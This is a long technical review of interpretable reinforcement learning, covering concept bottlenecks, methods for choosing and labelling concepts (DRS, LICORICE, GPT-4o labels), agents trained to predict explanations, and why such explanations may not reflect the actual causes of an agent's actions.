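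The researchers then hid the opponent while leaving it in play. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to about the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible. Importance maps, a post hoc method that highlights the parts of an image that influence a decision, had not revealed this problem. They had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible for a Pong player.

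Hiding the opponent also creates an image unlike any the deep agents had trained on, which could have caused some of their trouble. Delfosse and colleagues also ran a cleaner test in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This breaks the link between paddle and ball without removing anything from the screen.

The problem was simple to fix by removing the opponent from the SCoBot's list of objects and retraining the agent. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before, and could also play with the opponent hidden. The SCoBot's tree had given a reason to suspect the opponent's paddle. Someone with only a deep agent could have discovered the shortcut by running the same tests, but would have needed another reason to suspect the paddle.

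### Later work

The obvious next step is to replace the memory reader with a learned object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues cite work in which swapping in such extractors after training lowered scores, and later work that improved the results by training the agent with the extractor in place. Lists of objects also don't suit every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent must navigate a maze, which the properties of individual objects don't describe.

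*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the choice of concepts, but so far only binary ones. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation, notes that most designs still assume a single concept layer and concepts that are easy to perceive. It asks how to handle concepts that depend on one another, and says the most pressing need is for studies of whether these layers help people in practice.

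## Choosing and labelling the concepts

A builder has to decide which concepts go into the layer, then find someone or something to label each concept correctly in hundreds or thousands of states. The layer is of little use if either step goes wrong, for example if the list omits the key's position or if half the labels are wrong.

### Where concepts come from

A domain expert can choose the concepts that matter in the task and label examples of them, which keeps each concept close to its ordinary meaning. But expert time is expensive, and the expert may leave out something the agent needs. Agents also visit millions of states, too many to label by hand, and Ye and colleagues warn that tired labellers make mistakes.

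A simulator's variables provide nearly exact labels at every step without manual labelling. Ye and colleagues took these variables from the source code of three simple environments and from reverse-engineered versions of the Atari games Boxing and Pong. The variables exist only in simulation, so an agent that moves to a real robot needs another source of labels. Some are also hard for people to use. The Pong list includes the paddle's jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values. Few people could check it by watching the game.

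Agents that combine an object detector with hand-written relations, as SCoBots do, need a detector that works on their images and a person to define each relation. The definitions often don't carry over to a new environment. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) shows that "left of" needs a different definition in each of three Atari games. In Kangaroo, the player is to the left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, height doesn't matter. In Skiing, the player's position is measured relative to the midpoint between two flags.

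GRAIL gets a general definition of each relation from a language model, then adjusts it by training on reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. In simplified versions of the games, its agents did at least as well as agents with hand-written relations. But if the penalty is too weak, the relations can lose their meaning. In Skiing, the learned "left" covered a diagonal region above each flag. This suits a skier who has to start turning early, but it isn't what most people mean by "left". GRAIL agents also have an ordinary neural policy alongside their rules, which can choose actions without using the rules.

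A language model can also propose the whole list, but someone has to check it. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that lists for recognising birds in photographs still included "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and several descriptions of birdsong after filtering. *CDE* (2025) uses the outlines of objects as its concepts, so it doesn't need a new list for each environment. A vision-language model supplies the training targets, but its output may be wrong, so the policy doesn't receive it directly.

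Finally, a builder can look for concepts in an agent that has already learned the task. *Prism* does this by clustering hidden states. Debole and colleagues describe a similar method for image classifiers, called Discover-then-Name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each hidden state into a few active features, and names the features with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These methods need no concept labels, but the builder can't request a particular concept, and each name is a guess that someone has to test. The names may not carry over to another agent, because separately trained networks can divide the same game into different concepts.

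### When the list leaves something out

Suppose a key is equally likely to be on the agent's left or right. The agent reaches once, earning a reward of $w$ if it picks the correct side and nothing otherwise. Its only concepts are "carrying the key" and "door open", and both are "no" in either case. The policy therefore has to reach left with the same probability $p$ in both states, and its expected reward is

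$$\tfrac12\, p\, w + \tfrac12\,(1-p)\, w = \tfrac{w}{2}$$

No value of $p$ improves on this, but an unconstrained agent that sees the key earns $w$. The concept predictor made no mistakes, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Raman, Milani and Fang use many such pairs of states in a proof in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. A pair yields its full reward if the list of concepts distinguishes its two states, and half if it doesn't. Picking the best list of a given length is then a standard covering problem, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. Trying every list is impractical even for small tasks, because there are about 7.7 billion ways to choose 11 concepts from 44 and each list would need its own trained policy.

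The loss can be much smaller if the agent has time to recover. In another of their examples, four numbered squares form a ring, and the agent earns 1 for each step that it starts on square 1 or 3. The concept "even-numbered" is enough to play perfectly, because the agent can stay on odd squares and move off even ones. If its only concept is "divisible by three", squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same, so it moves off square 1 when it should stay. But it soon reaches square 3 and stays there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average value is 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

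In a simulator, a builder can test the concept list before labelling any images by training one policy on the correct concept values and comparing it with an unconstrained baseline. If the first policy earns clearly less reward after enough training, the list is probably missing something. The test should include many starting layouts, since a list can be adequate for some and not others.

### Decision-Relevant Selection

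Raman and colleagues count a concept as relevant to decisions if removing it would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. Their method, Decision-Relevant Selection or DRS, starts with an ordinary trained agent and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states is the largest difference for any action:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \left| Q(s,a) - Q(s',a) \right|$$

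The abstraction error $\epsilon$ of a list is the largest distance between two states that have the same concept values. In the example with the key on the left or right, it is $w$. If $V^*$ is the value of the best unconstrained policy and $V_c$ the value of the best policy that uses the list, then

$$V^*(s) - V_c(s) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A list with no abstraction error therefore does not reduce performance. For other lists, the bound is usually too loose to predict performance. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the right-hand side is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.005.

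To choose a list, DRS records 200,000 steps of the trained agent's behaviour and groups together states in which every candidate concept has the same value. An optimisation program then picks up to $k$ concepts to minimise

$$\sum_{s,s'} D(s,s')\,\bigl(1 - Y_{s,s'}\bigr)$$

where $Y_{s,s'}$ is 1 if the program counts the pair as separated, which requires at least one chosen concept to differ between the two states. The list normally also has to separate at least 75% of the pairs in which the trained agent acts differently. The selection takes less than ten minutes, not counting the time needed to train the first agent. If the estimates of $Q$ are slightly wrong, the abstraction error rises by at most four times the largest mistake.

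Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the list with the smallest possible $\epsilon$ if it must separate pairs in order of distance and has no 75% requirement. They dropped the ordering rule in their experiments because it was too strict and lowered performance on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested.

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with random choice and two simple ways of ranking concepts, keeping a quarter of the candidates each time. With correct concept values, DRS earned 159% more reward than the best alternative on CartPole, 28% more on a key-and-door task and 5% more in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When the agents had to predict the concepts from images, DRS was among the best methods in all four environments, including Pong. Raman and colleagues suggest that its Pong concepts made better use of uncertainty. The result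 may instead be due to the predictors passing on unrounded scores, which can carry information that the list of concepts leaves out.

A variant called DRS-log allows for mistakes by the concept predictor. If two states differ in a concept and the predictor is right with probability $\delta$ in each, its outputs differ with probability $\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$. This probability is 90.5% for a 95% accurate predictor and 74.5% for an 85% accurate one. DRS-log therefore favours concepts the network can predict well. It assumes that errors are independent, which is often untrue for agents.

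In the key-and-door task, DRS typically chose three of the four concepts for the agent's direction, which the simple rankings missed. It chose none for the column of the key or door. An agent can therefore make good decisions using a short list of concepts that doesn't show an observer where things are.

The healthcare test uses a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent chooses an insulin dose based on six values, such as blood glucose and recent carbohydrate intake. The researchers defined the concepts by hand as thresholds on those values, so predicting them is trivial. DRS earned 44% more reward than the best alternative in the main comparison. An appendix reports a lead of 131% for a concept list that seems to be the same length, so the size of the gain is unclear. The test involved no patients, although the paper calls this a real-world healthcare environment. It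 also didn't examine whether doctors would find the thresholds useful.

Raman and colleagues also applied DRS to bird photographs, for which researchers usually use 112 of the 312 available attributes. DRS chose the same 112, and a list of 80 gave almost the same accuracy. But ranking the attributes by how much they varied also produced the same 112, so this test doesn't show that DRS is better than a much simpler method.

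### LICORICE

Ye and colleagues assume that the builder already has a list and try to reduce the number of labels it needs. Their method, LICORICE, divides the labelling budget over several rounds, each with these steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep a random 10% of the states it visits (2% for CartPole), which avoids long runs of nearly identical images. Continue until there are four to ten times as many states as the round's budget can label.
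2. Train five concept predictors from scratch on the labels collected so far.
3. Request labels for the states on which the five disagree most, and retrain them after each batch of labels.
4. Train the agent's own concept predictor on all the labels.
5. Freeze it and train the action predictor with PPO.

For a categorical concept, the disagreement in state $s$ is the share of the five predictors, $\tilde g_1$ to $\tilde g_5$, that don't give the most common answer:

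$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_c \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \left[\tilde g_i(s) = c\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if predictor $i$ answers $c$ and 0 otherwise. If three predictors answer that the door is closed and two answer that it is open, the disagreement is 0.4. For a continuous value, LICORICE uses the variance of the predictions.

On DoorKey, the budget of 300 labels covers two rounds of 150. Each round collects 1,500 candidate states, which takes about 15,000 steps. One label gives the values of all twelve concepts, so the full budget requires 3,600 separate answers.

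In Boxing and Pong, the action predictor can get stuck in a poor strategy early in training. LICORICE therefore trains a new predictor from scratch at the end, with a penalty for acting too differently from the old one. The penalty keeps the agent in the kinds of states it has labels for.

The table compares LICORICE with the best of three simpler methods. One labels the first states the agent visits, another labels the most disputed early states, and the third labels randomly chosen states it visits until the budget runs out. Rewards are percentages of the reward an agent got when given the correct concept values directly. In DynamicObstacles, the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls.

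| Environment | Labelled states | LICORICE: reward | LICORICE: concept error | Best simpler method: reward | GPT-4o labels: reward | GPT-4o labels: concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 36% | 6% | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 89% | 83% | 31% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 99% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 96% | 22% | 98% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 98% | 13% | 71% |

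The concept error is the mean squared error in CartPole, whose concepts are continuous, and the share of wrong values in the other environments.

These percentages don't include any loss in score from an incomplete list of concepts, because the agent that sets the maximum uses the same list. In Boxing, that maximum was 86 points, while Delfosse and colleagues' unguided SCoBot scored 97. The two agents trained differently, but the gap is a reason to check whether the list is complete.

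High reward doesn't show that the concept values are right, so a builder has to measure concept accuracy separately. With only 1,000 labels, the Pong agent earned 99% of the maximum reward while 65% of its concept values were wrong. Some of the wrong values were probably close to correct, since the Pong test required an exact match among hundreds of options, whereas the Boxing test accepted anything within five pixels.

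Without disagreement-based selection, reward fell to 82% in DoorKey but stayed at 99% in Boxing. Reward fell to 58% in DynamicObstacles, but poor labels may not have been the cause, because the concept error stayed at zero and results varied widely between the five runs.

The label counts are also somewhat optimistic. Ye and colleagues chose the number of rounds that gave the best combination of reward and concept accuracy, and the budgets don't include labels used in the other trials. A builder who pays for labels would have to guess the number of rounds or pay for the trials too. Ye and colleagues describe the labels as human annotation, but they come from the simulators, and people would make more mistakes.

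### What happened when GPT-4o supplied the labels

Ye and colleagues then replaced the simulator's labels with answers from GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The results (last two columns of the table) were fairly good in the two grid worlds and poor elsewhere.

On DoorKey, GPT-4o got the state of the door wrong 38% of the time, even though the prompt explained what an open door looks like. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. In both grid worlds, the agent's concept error was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so the network seems to have learned GPT-4o's mistakes.

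The DoorKey agent still earned 83% of the maximum reward, perhaps because its action predictor could learn to compensate for consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o always placed the key one square too far to the right, for example, the agent could learn to pick up the key even though its readout gave the wrong position.

On CartPole, GPT-4o was worst at estimating speeds, which requires comparing several images. The pole's angle is always within 0.21 of zero, so a labeller that answered zero every time would have a squared error of at most 0.044. GPT-4o's squared error of 0.01 is therefore less impressive than it looks. More labels didn't always help. In Boxing, reward fell from 34% with 1,000 labels to 22% with 3,000. Newer models may do better, so a builder should test a current one on a few hundred states with known values before using it.

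### Accurate labels with the wrong meaning

Debole and colleagues tested CLIP, Grounding DINO (which finds objects that match a description) and LLaVA (which answers questions about images) as labellers for image classifiers. Each cell below gives precision (the share of reported concepts that were present) followed by recall (the share of concepts present that the model reported), both averaged over concepts.

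| Labeller | Computer-generated shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

All three did worst on the simplest images. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too unlike the models' training data. Game screens and simulated rooms could have the same problem.

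LLaVA's prompt also included the image's class, such as the species of bird, so the model could have answered some questions from general knowledge without using the photograph. For the celebrity photographs, the class was the person's gender, which the classifier had to predict. The concepts for these photographs had the highest leakage in the study, and the prompt may be part of the reason. A builder who uses a model to label an agent's states should therefore leave the correct action and the reward out of the prompt.

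Even accurate labels don't guarantee that a concept has its intended meaning. Debole and colleagues also trained a classifier on the correct labels for the computer-generated shapes. Its concepts were almost perfectly accurate but still leaked some information about the answer. They illustrate the problem with a concept labelled "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture, because the name helps the classifier recognise men.

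A concept predictor can also match its labels for the wrong reason. Suppose that during training, a door is always open when the agent is in the second room and closed otherwise. The predictor for "door open" could then detect only which room the agent is in and be right every time. It would fail if someone opened the door while the agent was in the first room. A builder can look for such shortcuts by testing the predictor in states that break the usual patterns.

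### Combining a model with a few expert labels

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, combine a pretrained model with labels from a human expert. The model turns each image into a vector, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process extends the expert's labels to images with similar vectors. The Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so the expert can concentrate on the concepts where uncertainty is highest.

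With 340 labelled images of computer-generated shapes, the combined method's concept predictions scored 0.91 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. An ordinary concept bottleneck with the same number of labelled images scored 0.77. The best system that used only a model's labels scored 0.57, although it scored 0.96 on the classification task itself. On photographs of skin lesions, which are harder for these pretrained models, the combined method scored 0.67 and the best model-only system scored 0.42.

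These experiments used fixed sets of images. For an agent, the expert would have to keep adding labels during training, as in LICORICE. While the agent trains in a simulator, the simulator could provide most of the labels, and the expert would then label images from the real environment.

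## Training an agent to caption or explain while it acts

An agent with an explanation head also needs labels, usually sentences. Learning to predict the words can help the agent learn a task that it fails to learn from reward alone, even though it doesn't act on the words it predicts.

### Adding the head

Lampinen and colleagues built an agent in which an image encoder and a memory produce a hidden state of 512 numbers. The policy, the value estimate and the explanation head all use this state, and the explanation head generates its sentence word by word.

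Training adds a text loss, with a weight $\lambda$, to the reinforcement learning loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_i \ln q(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, h)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the correct sentence and $h$ is the hidden state. If the head gives the correct word "triangle" a probability of 25%, that word adds 1.39 to the text loss. Reducing that loss makes the hidden state carry information about shape.

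Lampinen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.033 in most experiments and 0.2 in the most complicated ones, so that the text loss started about as large as the reinforcement learning losses. Such a weight can't simply be copied to another agent, because its effect depends on whether the loss is added up or averaged over the words. Nasir and colleagues use a weight of 1 but average the loss over 90 words instead of adding it up, so each word counts for 0.011, a third of its weight in most of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments.

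In both projects, a program writes the correct sentences during training by filling in templates from the simulator's records. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that people could annotate recordings instead, but they didn't test this. Training uses these sentences only to calculate the loss. The agent never receives them as input, so it can run without them after training.

### Predicting the instruction

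Hermann and colleagues' 2017 agent had an early form of this head. In one test, the agent stood in a room with two objects and received a one-word instruction, such as "ladder" or "striped". The reward was 1 for picking the matching object and −1 for picking the other. The head had to predict the instruction word from the current image.

This output shared its image layers with the policy and its final layer with the part of the network that read instructions. Learning to name what was in view could therefore help the agent connect words with images. Unlike later explanation heads, this output didn't use the agent's memory and could predict only one word. The target was the same whichever way the agent faced, so the output was sometimes trained to predict "ladder" from an image of a wall.

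The fastest-learning agent combined word prediction with three other tasks: predicting the next image, predicting rewards and extra practice at estimating values. The result shows that extra predictions made learning possible, but not how much word prediction contributed.

### Finding the odd one out

Lampinen and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent has to compare objects. In the 2D version, four objects lie in a room of 9 by 9 squares. They differ in colour, shape, texture and position, and one object has a unique value for one of these features. The other features come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons, so the agent has to consider all four objects to find the odd one out. It earns a reward of 1 for walking onto that object and 0 for any other. The 3D version replaces shape with size and gives the agent a first-person view, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

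The agent learned to predict two kinds of sentence. A property explanation describes the object next to the agent, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A reward explanation comes after the agent chooses an object, as in "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, the explanation lists the features that the chosen object shares with others.

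A harder set of tasks required the agent to run experiments. Each episode had four trials, and only one feature, such as colour, determined the reward in all of them, but the agent wasn't told which. In each of the first three trials, it could use a magic wand to change the colour, shape or texture of one object. If two objects were red and two were blue, for example, the agent could turn one red object blue, then pick up the remaining red object to find out whether colour determined the reward. In the last trial the wand didn't work, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, and the right choice earned a reward of 10 instead of 1.

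The table gives the percentage of correct choices near the end of training, averaged over three to five runs. Picking at random among the four objects would be correct 25% of the time.

| Task | Predicting explanations | No explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments, features all the same at the start | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, features in pairs at the start | 90.5% | 24.6% |

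The 61.9% in the first row comes from partial learning. Without explanations, the 2D agents learned to solve the task when the relevant feature was position and sometimes when it was colour, but hardly ever when it was shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made position and colour the only relevant features, agents without explanations learned as fast as agents with them.

In the experimentation tasks, the reward explanations also named the feature that mattered, even after a wrong choice. The agent therefore received the hidden answer as a training target, while the comparison agent had to infer it from rewards. This is much more help than a caption of the scene would give. The agent still had to work out the answer at test time, because it had no access to the explanations.

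### Choosing between explanations of the same reward

Explanations can also determine what an agent learns when several rules earn the same reward. In another experiment, the target object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by looking for any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which rule it had learned.

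Agents without explanations chose the unique colour 55% of the time, the unique shape 24% and the unique texture 15%. Lampinen and colleagues trained other agents on sentences that mentioned only one feature. Those that learned about colour chose the unique colour 96% of the time, those that learned about shape chose the unique shape 88% of the time, and those that learned about texture chose the unique texture 86% of the time. The rewards were identical in every case, so the difference came from the text.

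In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in agents that learned by imitating an expert, without reward. Agents trained on sentences about shape again tended to choose by shape.

This makes the choice of sentences part of designing the agent's behaviour. If a template mentions colour because colour is easy to label, the agent may learn to rely on colour when shape matters instead.

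### Which sentences help

Lampinen and colleagues tested several other ways of giving the 2D agent the same or similar information:

- **Explanations as input.** Agents that received the sentences as input did no better than agents without them. Agents that both received and predicted them did worse than those that only predicted them, probably because they could copy the sentence without learning the structure of the task.
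- **Sentences unrelated to the agent's behaviour.** When the sentences were true of something in the room but unrelated to what the agent was doing, it learned the basic task much more slowly and the experimentation tasks not at all.
- **Random sentences.** These gave no benefit, so practice at predicting structured text doesn't explain the gains.
- **Lessons about properties.** In half of its episodes, another agent received a word such as "red" and earned reward for choosing the matching object. This hardly helped it find the odd one out.

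Either property or reward explanations were enough for agents to learn the basic 2D task, but they learned faster with both. Property explanations were more useful in 3D, perhaps because they taught the agent what to remember about each object. In the harder experimentation tasks, agents learned nothing without reward explanations.

None of these tests had the agent predict the same facts as numbers or categories instead of sentences. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that predictions without language could probably serve the same purpose. Their results are strong evidence that predicting relevant facts helps an agent, but they don't show that those facts need to be in words.

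### Describing the agent's own state

Nasir and colleagues extend the idea with STRAT (State-Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task), in which the agent describes its situation at every step. The description has 90 tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), of which 24 can change and the rest belong to the template.

| Part of the description | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Position and direction | Simulator state |
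| Goal | Rules of the task |
| Current subgoal | Plan worked out from those rules |
| Last action, and whether it brought the agent "closer", "farther" or "same" | The action taken and the change in the agent's value estimate |
| Inventory | Simulator state |

A program finds the subgoals by working backwards from the goal. If the agent has to hold a purple square, and the square appears only after the agent picks up a yellow ball, the first subgoal is to pick up the ball. The program moves on to the next subgoal when it detects that the agent has completed the current one.

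For the progress label, the program compares the agent's value estimates before and after the action, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A rise of more than 0.00001 counts as "closer" and an equally large fall as "farther". The labels depend on the accuracy of these estimates, which are poor at first, but replacing them with labels based on distance made little difference to performance.

The researchers tested STRAT on 60 tasks in 9-by-9 grids, with 10 training runs per task. The agent sees only a 5-by-5 area and isn't told the goal or the rules. If it succeeds, it gets one reward at the end, which is larger for faster solutions. The baseline was the same agent trained with PPO without the text loss.

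| Tasks (15 of each) | What the agent has to do | STRAT compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Reach or hold an object already in the grid | Both solved them |
| Medium | Create an object by walking or picking things up, then reach or hold it | Better on all 15 |
| Hard | Create an object and put one object beside another | Better on about 40%; neither solved the rest |
| Hardest | Line up two objects at an earlier stage as well | Neither solved them |

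STRAT's lead was large on some medium tasks but small on others. Even on the hard tasks where it helped, its rewards were often low.

Nasir and colleagues then removed parts of the description on two medium tasks. Predicting only the goal and subgoal didn't help much, with an average reward of around 0.1. Predicting only the position and the last action worked well, as did the full description without the action line. Removing the position made performance clearly worse.

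The failure of goals and subgoals is surprising, since they seem to be the most useful facts about a task. One possible reason is that the goal stays the same throughout a task, so the head can memorize that line without changing the hidden state. The subgoal changes only when the agent completes a stage, which a struggling agent rarely does. The agent's position changes constantly, and because the agent sees only part of the grid, its memory must track its movements to predict that position.

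The version with only position and action also did well, so the results don't support Nasir and colleagues' conclusion that the agent needs every part of the description. On one of the two tasks, the full description had a lower average than both of the successful shorter versions. A builder could reasonably start with a few facts that the agent must remember and that change often, then add others if they help.

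### Why predicting text might improve learning

The simplest explanation is that text gives the agent more to learn from. In STRAT's tasks, an episode can last 243 steps and has one reward, while the agent predicts 24 changeable tokens at each step, or 5,832 over a full episode. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2D task, the agents became good at predicting the sentences well before they mastered the task, which fits this account.

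But the number of predictions can't be the only reason explanations help. Lampinen and colleagues' 2D agents also learned to reconstruct their input images, which required many more predictions per step than the sentences did. Agents trained without explanations still couldn't solve the task, and agents trained with them could solve it without reconstructing images.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* gives a cleaner test because its task involves no language. The agent and its environment take random turns adding digits to a binary number, and the agent earns a reward at the end if the number is divisible by $k$. To play well, the agent has to track the remainder. Adding an output trained to predict the remainder helped mainly when $k$ was large. At $k = 11$, a probe recovered about three times as much information about the remainder from the agent with the extra output as from the agent trained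 on reward alone.

Predicting the latest digit gave the agent just as many targets, but it didn't help when $k$ was 3 and could even lower the reward. Frequent rewards for moving towards a good remainder, however, made the remainder about as easy to decode as training on the correct answer did. Frequent feedback therefore seems to help when it carries information that the agent needs and hasn't learned from the final reward.

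Explanations can help with more than sparse reward. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2023 study, imitation agents received the expert's correct action at every step, but they still learned the odd-one-out experiments better when they predicted explanations.

Nasir and colleagues propose a second reason, which is that text prevents representational collapse. In a collapse, an agent's hidden states vary in fewer and fewer independent ways, which leaves less room to distinguish one situation from another. One measure of this is the effective rank:

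$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The singular values measure how strongly the hidden states vary in each independent direction. The effective rank is 144 if 144 directions have equal shares, and 1 if all the variation is in one direction.

The researchers measured effective rank at 40 points during training, and it collapsed with PPO but not with STRAT. They also measured how many bits a probe needs to encode facts about the agent's situation as the probe learns from more data. Fewer bits mean that a fact is easier to extract. STRAT made it easier to extract whether the target was in view, but PPO did not. The description doesn't include this fact, so the text loss seems to have taught the agent more than the words it had to predict.

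It is hard to tell whether the richer hidden state caused the success or resulted from it. As Nasir and colleagues note, the rank also rises when an agent learns to complete the task, and a successful agent sees more varied situations. Feeding the same recorded episodes to both networks would remove that difference in experience. To show that preventing collapse is what improves performance, an experiment would still have to prevent it without using text.

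Neither account suggests that text will help an agent that never reaches the important situations. If an agent never lines up two objects, it gets no examples of what happens next. This may be why STRAT made no difference on the hardest tasks, and why predicting human instructions didn't help Ahuja and colleagues' agent with tasks that required exploration.

### Learning the text before the actions

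A shared network doesn't guarantee that the policy will benefit from what the head learns. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this with robot policies that learn by imitation. They also trained the policies to produce text describing plans, subtasks, movements and object locations. In one version, half of each training batch taught the model to produce text and the other half taught it to produce actions. In another, the model learned the text first, then the actions. Neither version produced text at test time.

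Across 90 simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, a model trained only on actions succeeded 67.4% of the time. Training on text and actions together raised this to 69.3%, and training on text first raised it to 72.8%. On a real robot, training on text first raised success from 50.5% to 69.4%, but the researchers didn't test training on both together there.

Chen and colleagues suspect that a model learning text and actions at once uses largely separate parameters for each, so the actions gain little from the text. They didn't examine the parameters. Their agents learned from demonstrations, so the order may matter less when an agent has to discover a solution through reward. Someone with a recorded dataset can try both orders with little extra labelling, because learning the text first uses the same sentences.

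## Why an added explanation may not describe what drives the action

Predicting sentences can make an agent better at its task, but the sentences may still be wrong about why it acts. An explanation head's sentence can't affect the action at the same step, and it can't affect later actions either. If $h_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, then

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad e_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = u(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

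Here $u$ is the agent's memory, which combines the old hidden state, the action and the next observation, but not the sentence $e_t$. Deleting the head after training would therefore not change the probability of any episode, unless a person or another agent reads the sentence and reacts to it, because that changes what the agent observes next.

### An agent with two hidden numbers

Suppose a key lies on the left or right side of a room, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for walking to the correct side. There is also a mat on the floor, which is on the same side as the key in 98% of episodes. The hidden state has two numbers. The first, $h_1$, is $+1$ if the mat is on the left and $-1$ if it is on the right. The second, $h_2$, records the side of the key in the same way. After training, the two outputs are

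$$\pi(\text{go left} \mid h) = \sigma(5h_1), \qquad q(\text{“because the key is on the left”} \mid h) = \sigma(5h_2)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into a probability.

| Mat, $h_1$ | Key, $h_2$ | Chance of going left | Chance of "because the key is on the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Flipping the second number changes the words and leaves the action alone. Flipping the first changes the action and leaves the words alone.

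Training does little to correct this. The text loss trains the head to state where the key is, which it has already learned to do. The policy succeeds in about 97% of episodes by following the mat and would succeed in 99% by following the key, so switching would increase its reward only slightly. An observer is also unlikely to notice. If the agent always takes the more likely action and prints the more likely sentence, there is a 36% chance that 50 episodes in a row will contain no mismatch.

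### Presence, truth and cause

Someone who trusts the sentence "I am going left because the key is on the left" could be relying on any of three claims:

- **Presence:** the hidden state contains the position of the key. A probe can check this.
- **Truth:** the key really is on the left. The simulator's records can check this.
- **Cause:** the position of the key led the agent to go left. To check this, someone has to change the position, in the room or in the hidden state, and see whether the action changes.

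In the example, presence and truth hold in every episode, but cause never does.

A true explanation may not reflect any information in the agent's hidden state, since the head that produces it can memorize a line that never changes. An explanation that does carry information from the state can also be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines systems that describe a network's hidden state in words and then try to reconstruct the state from the description. It points out that a description can contain enough information for the reconstruction and still say something false about the state.

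Most of the evidence about added prediction heads concerns what information is present in the agent's hidden state. In *SkyNet* (2026), such heads helped a card-playing agent represent cards it couldn't see. A linear probe of its hidden state explained about 17% of the variation in the total of the opponent's hidden cards, while probing an agent without these heads found nothing useful. This shows that the heads added some information to the hidden state, but not that the agent played differently because of it.

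Information can also stay as easy to decode while its role changes. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) studied a language model trained with reinforcement learning on a board game. After training, a probe could still decode whose turn it was with perfect accuracy, although that information had become much less prominent in the middle layers.

### What the training sentences teach

The correct sentence in training normally depends on the state of the environment, $s_t$, and sometimes on the action:

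$$y_t = T(s_t, a_t)$$

This formula does not include the policy's internal computation, so two agents that take the same actions in the same states get identical training sentences, even if one follows the mat and the other follows the key. The text loss rewards both agents for true sentences but not for naming the real cause of their actions.

Sentences generated from templates have this problem even when they contain the word "because". The target "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped", from the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, explains why the environment gave the reward. An agent that walked into the right object by accident would get the same sentence. A template may also lack words for the real cause. If it can mention keys but not mats, training cannot produce a faithful sentence in the example above.

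Explanations written by people are further removed from the network. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for almost 7,000 videos of people driving. The annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. The researchers used these guesses about human drivers to train a network that explains the decisions of another network, the controller. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can supply the controller's actual reasons as training data.

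### Do the sentences report beliefs?

Nasir and colleagues claim that the text from their agent, STRAT, shows what it believes. Presence and truth aren't enough to support this claim, because a belief usually also guides action. For example, an agent should go to the door if it believes it is carrying a key, and look for the key if it believes it isn't.

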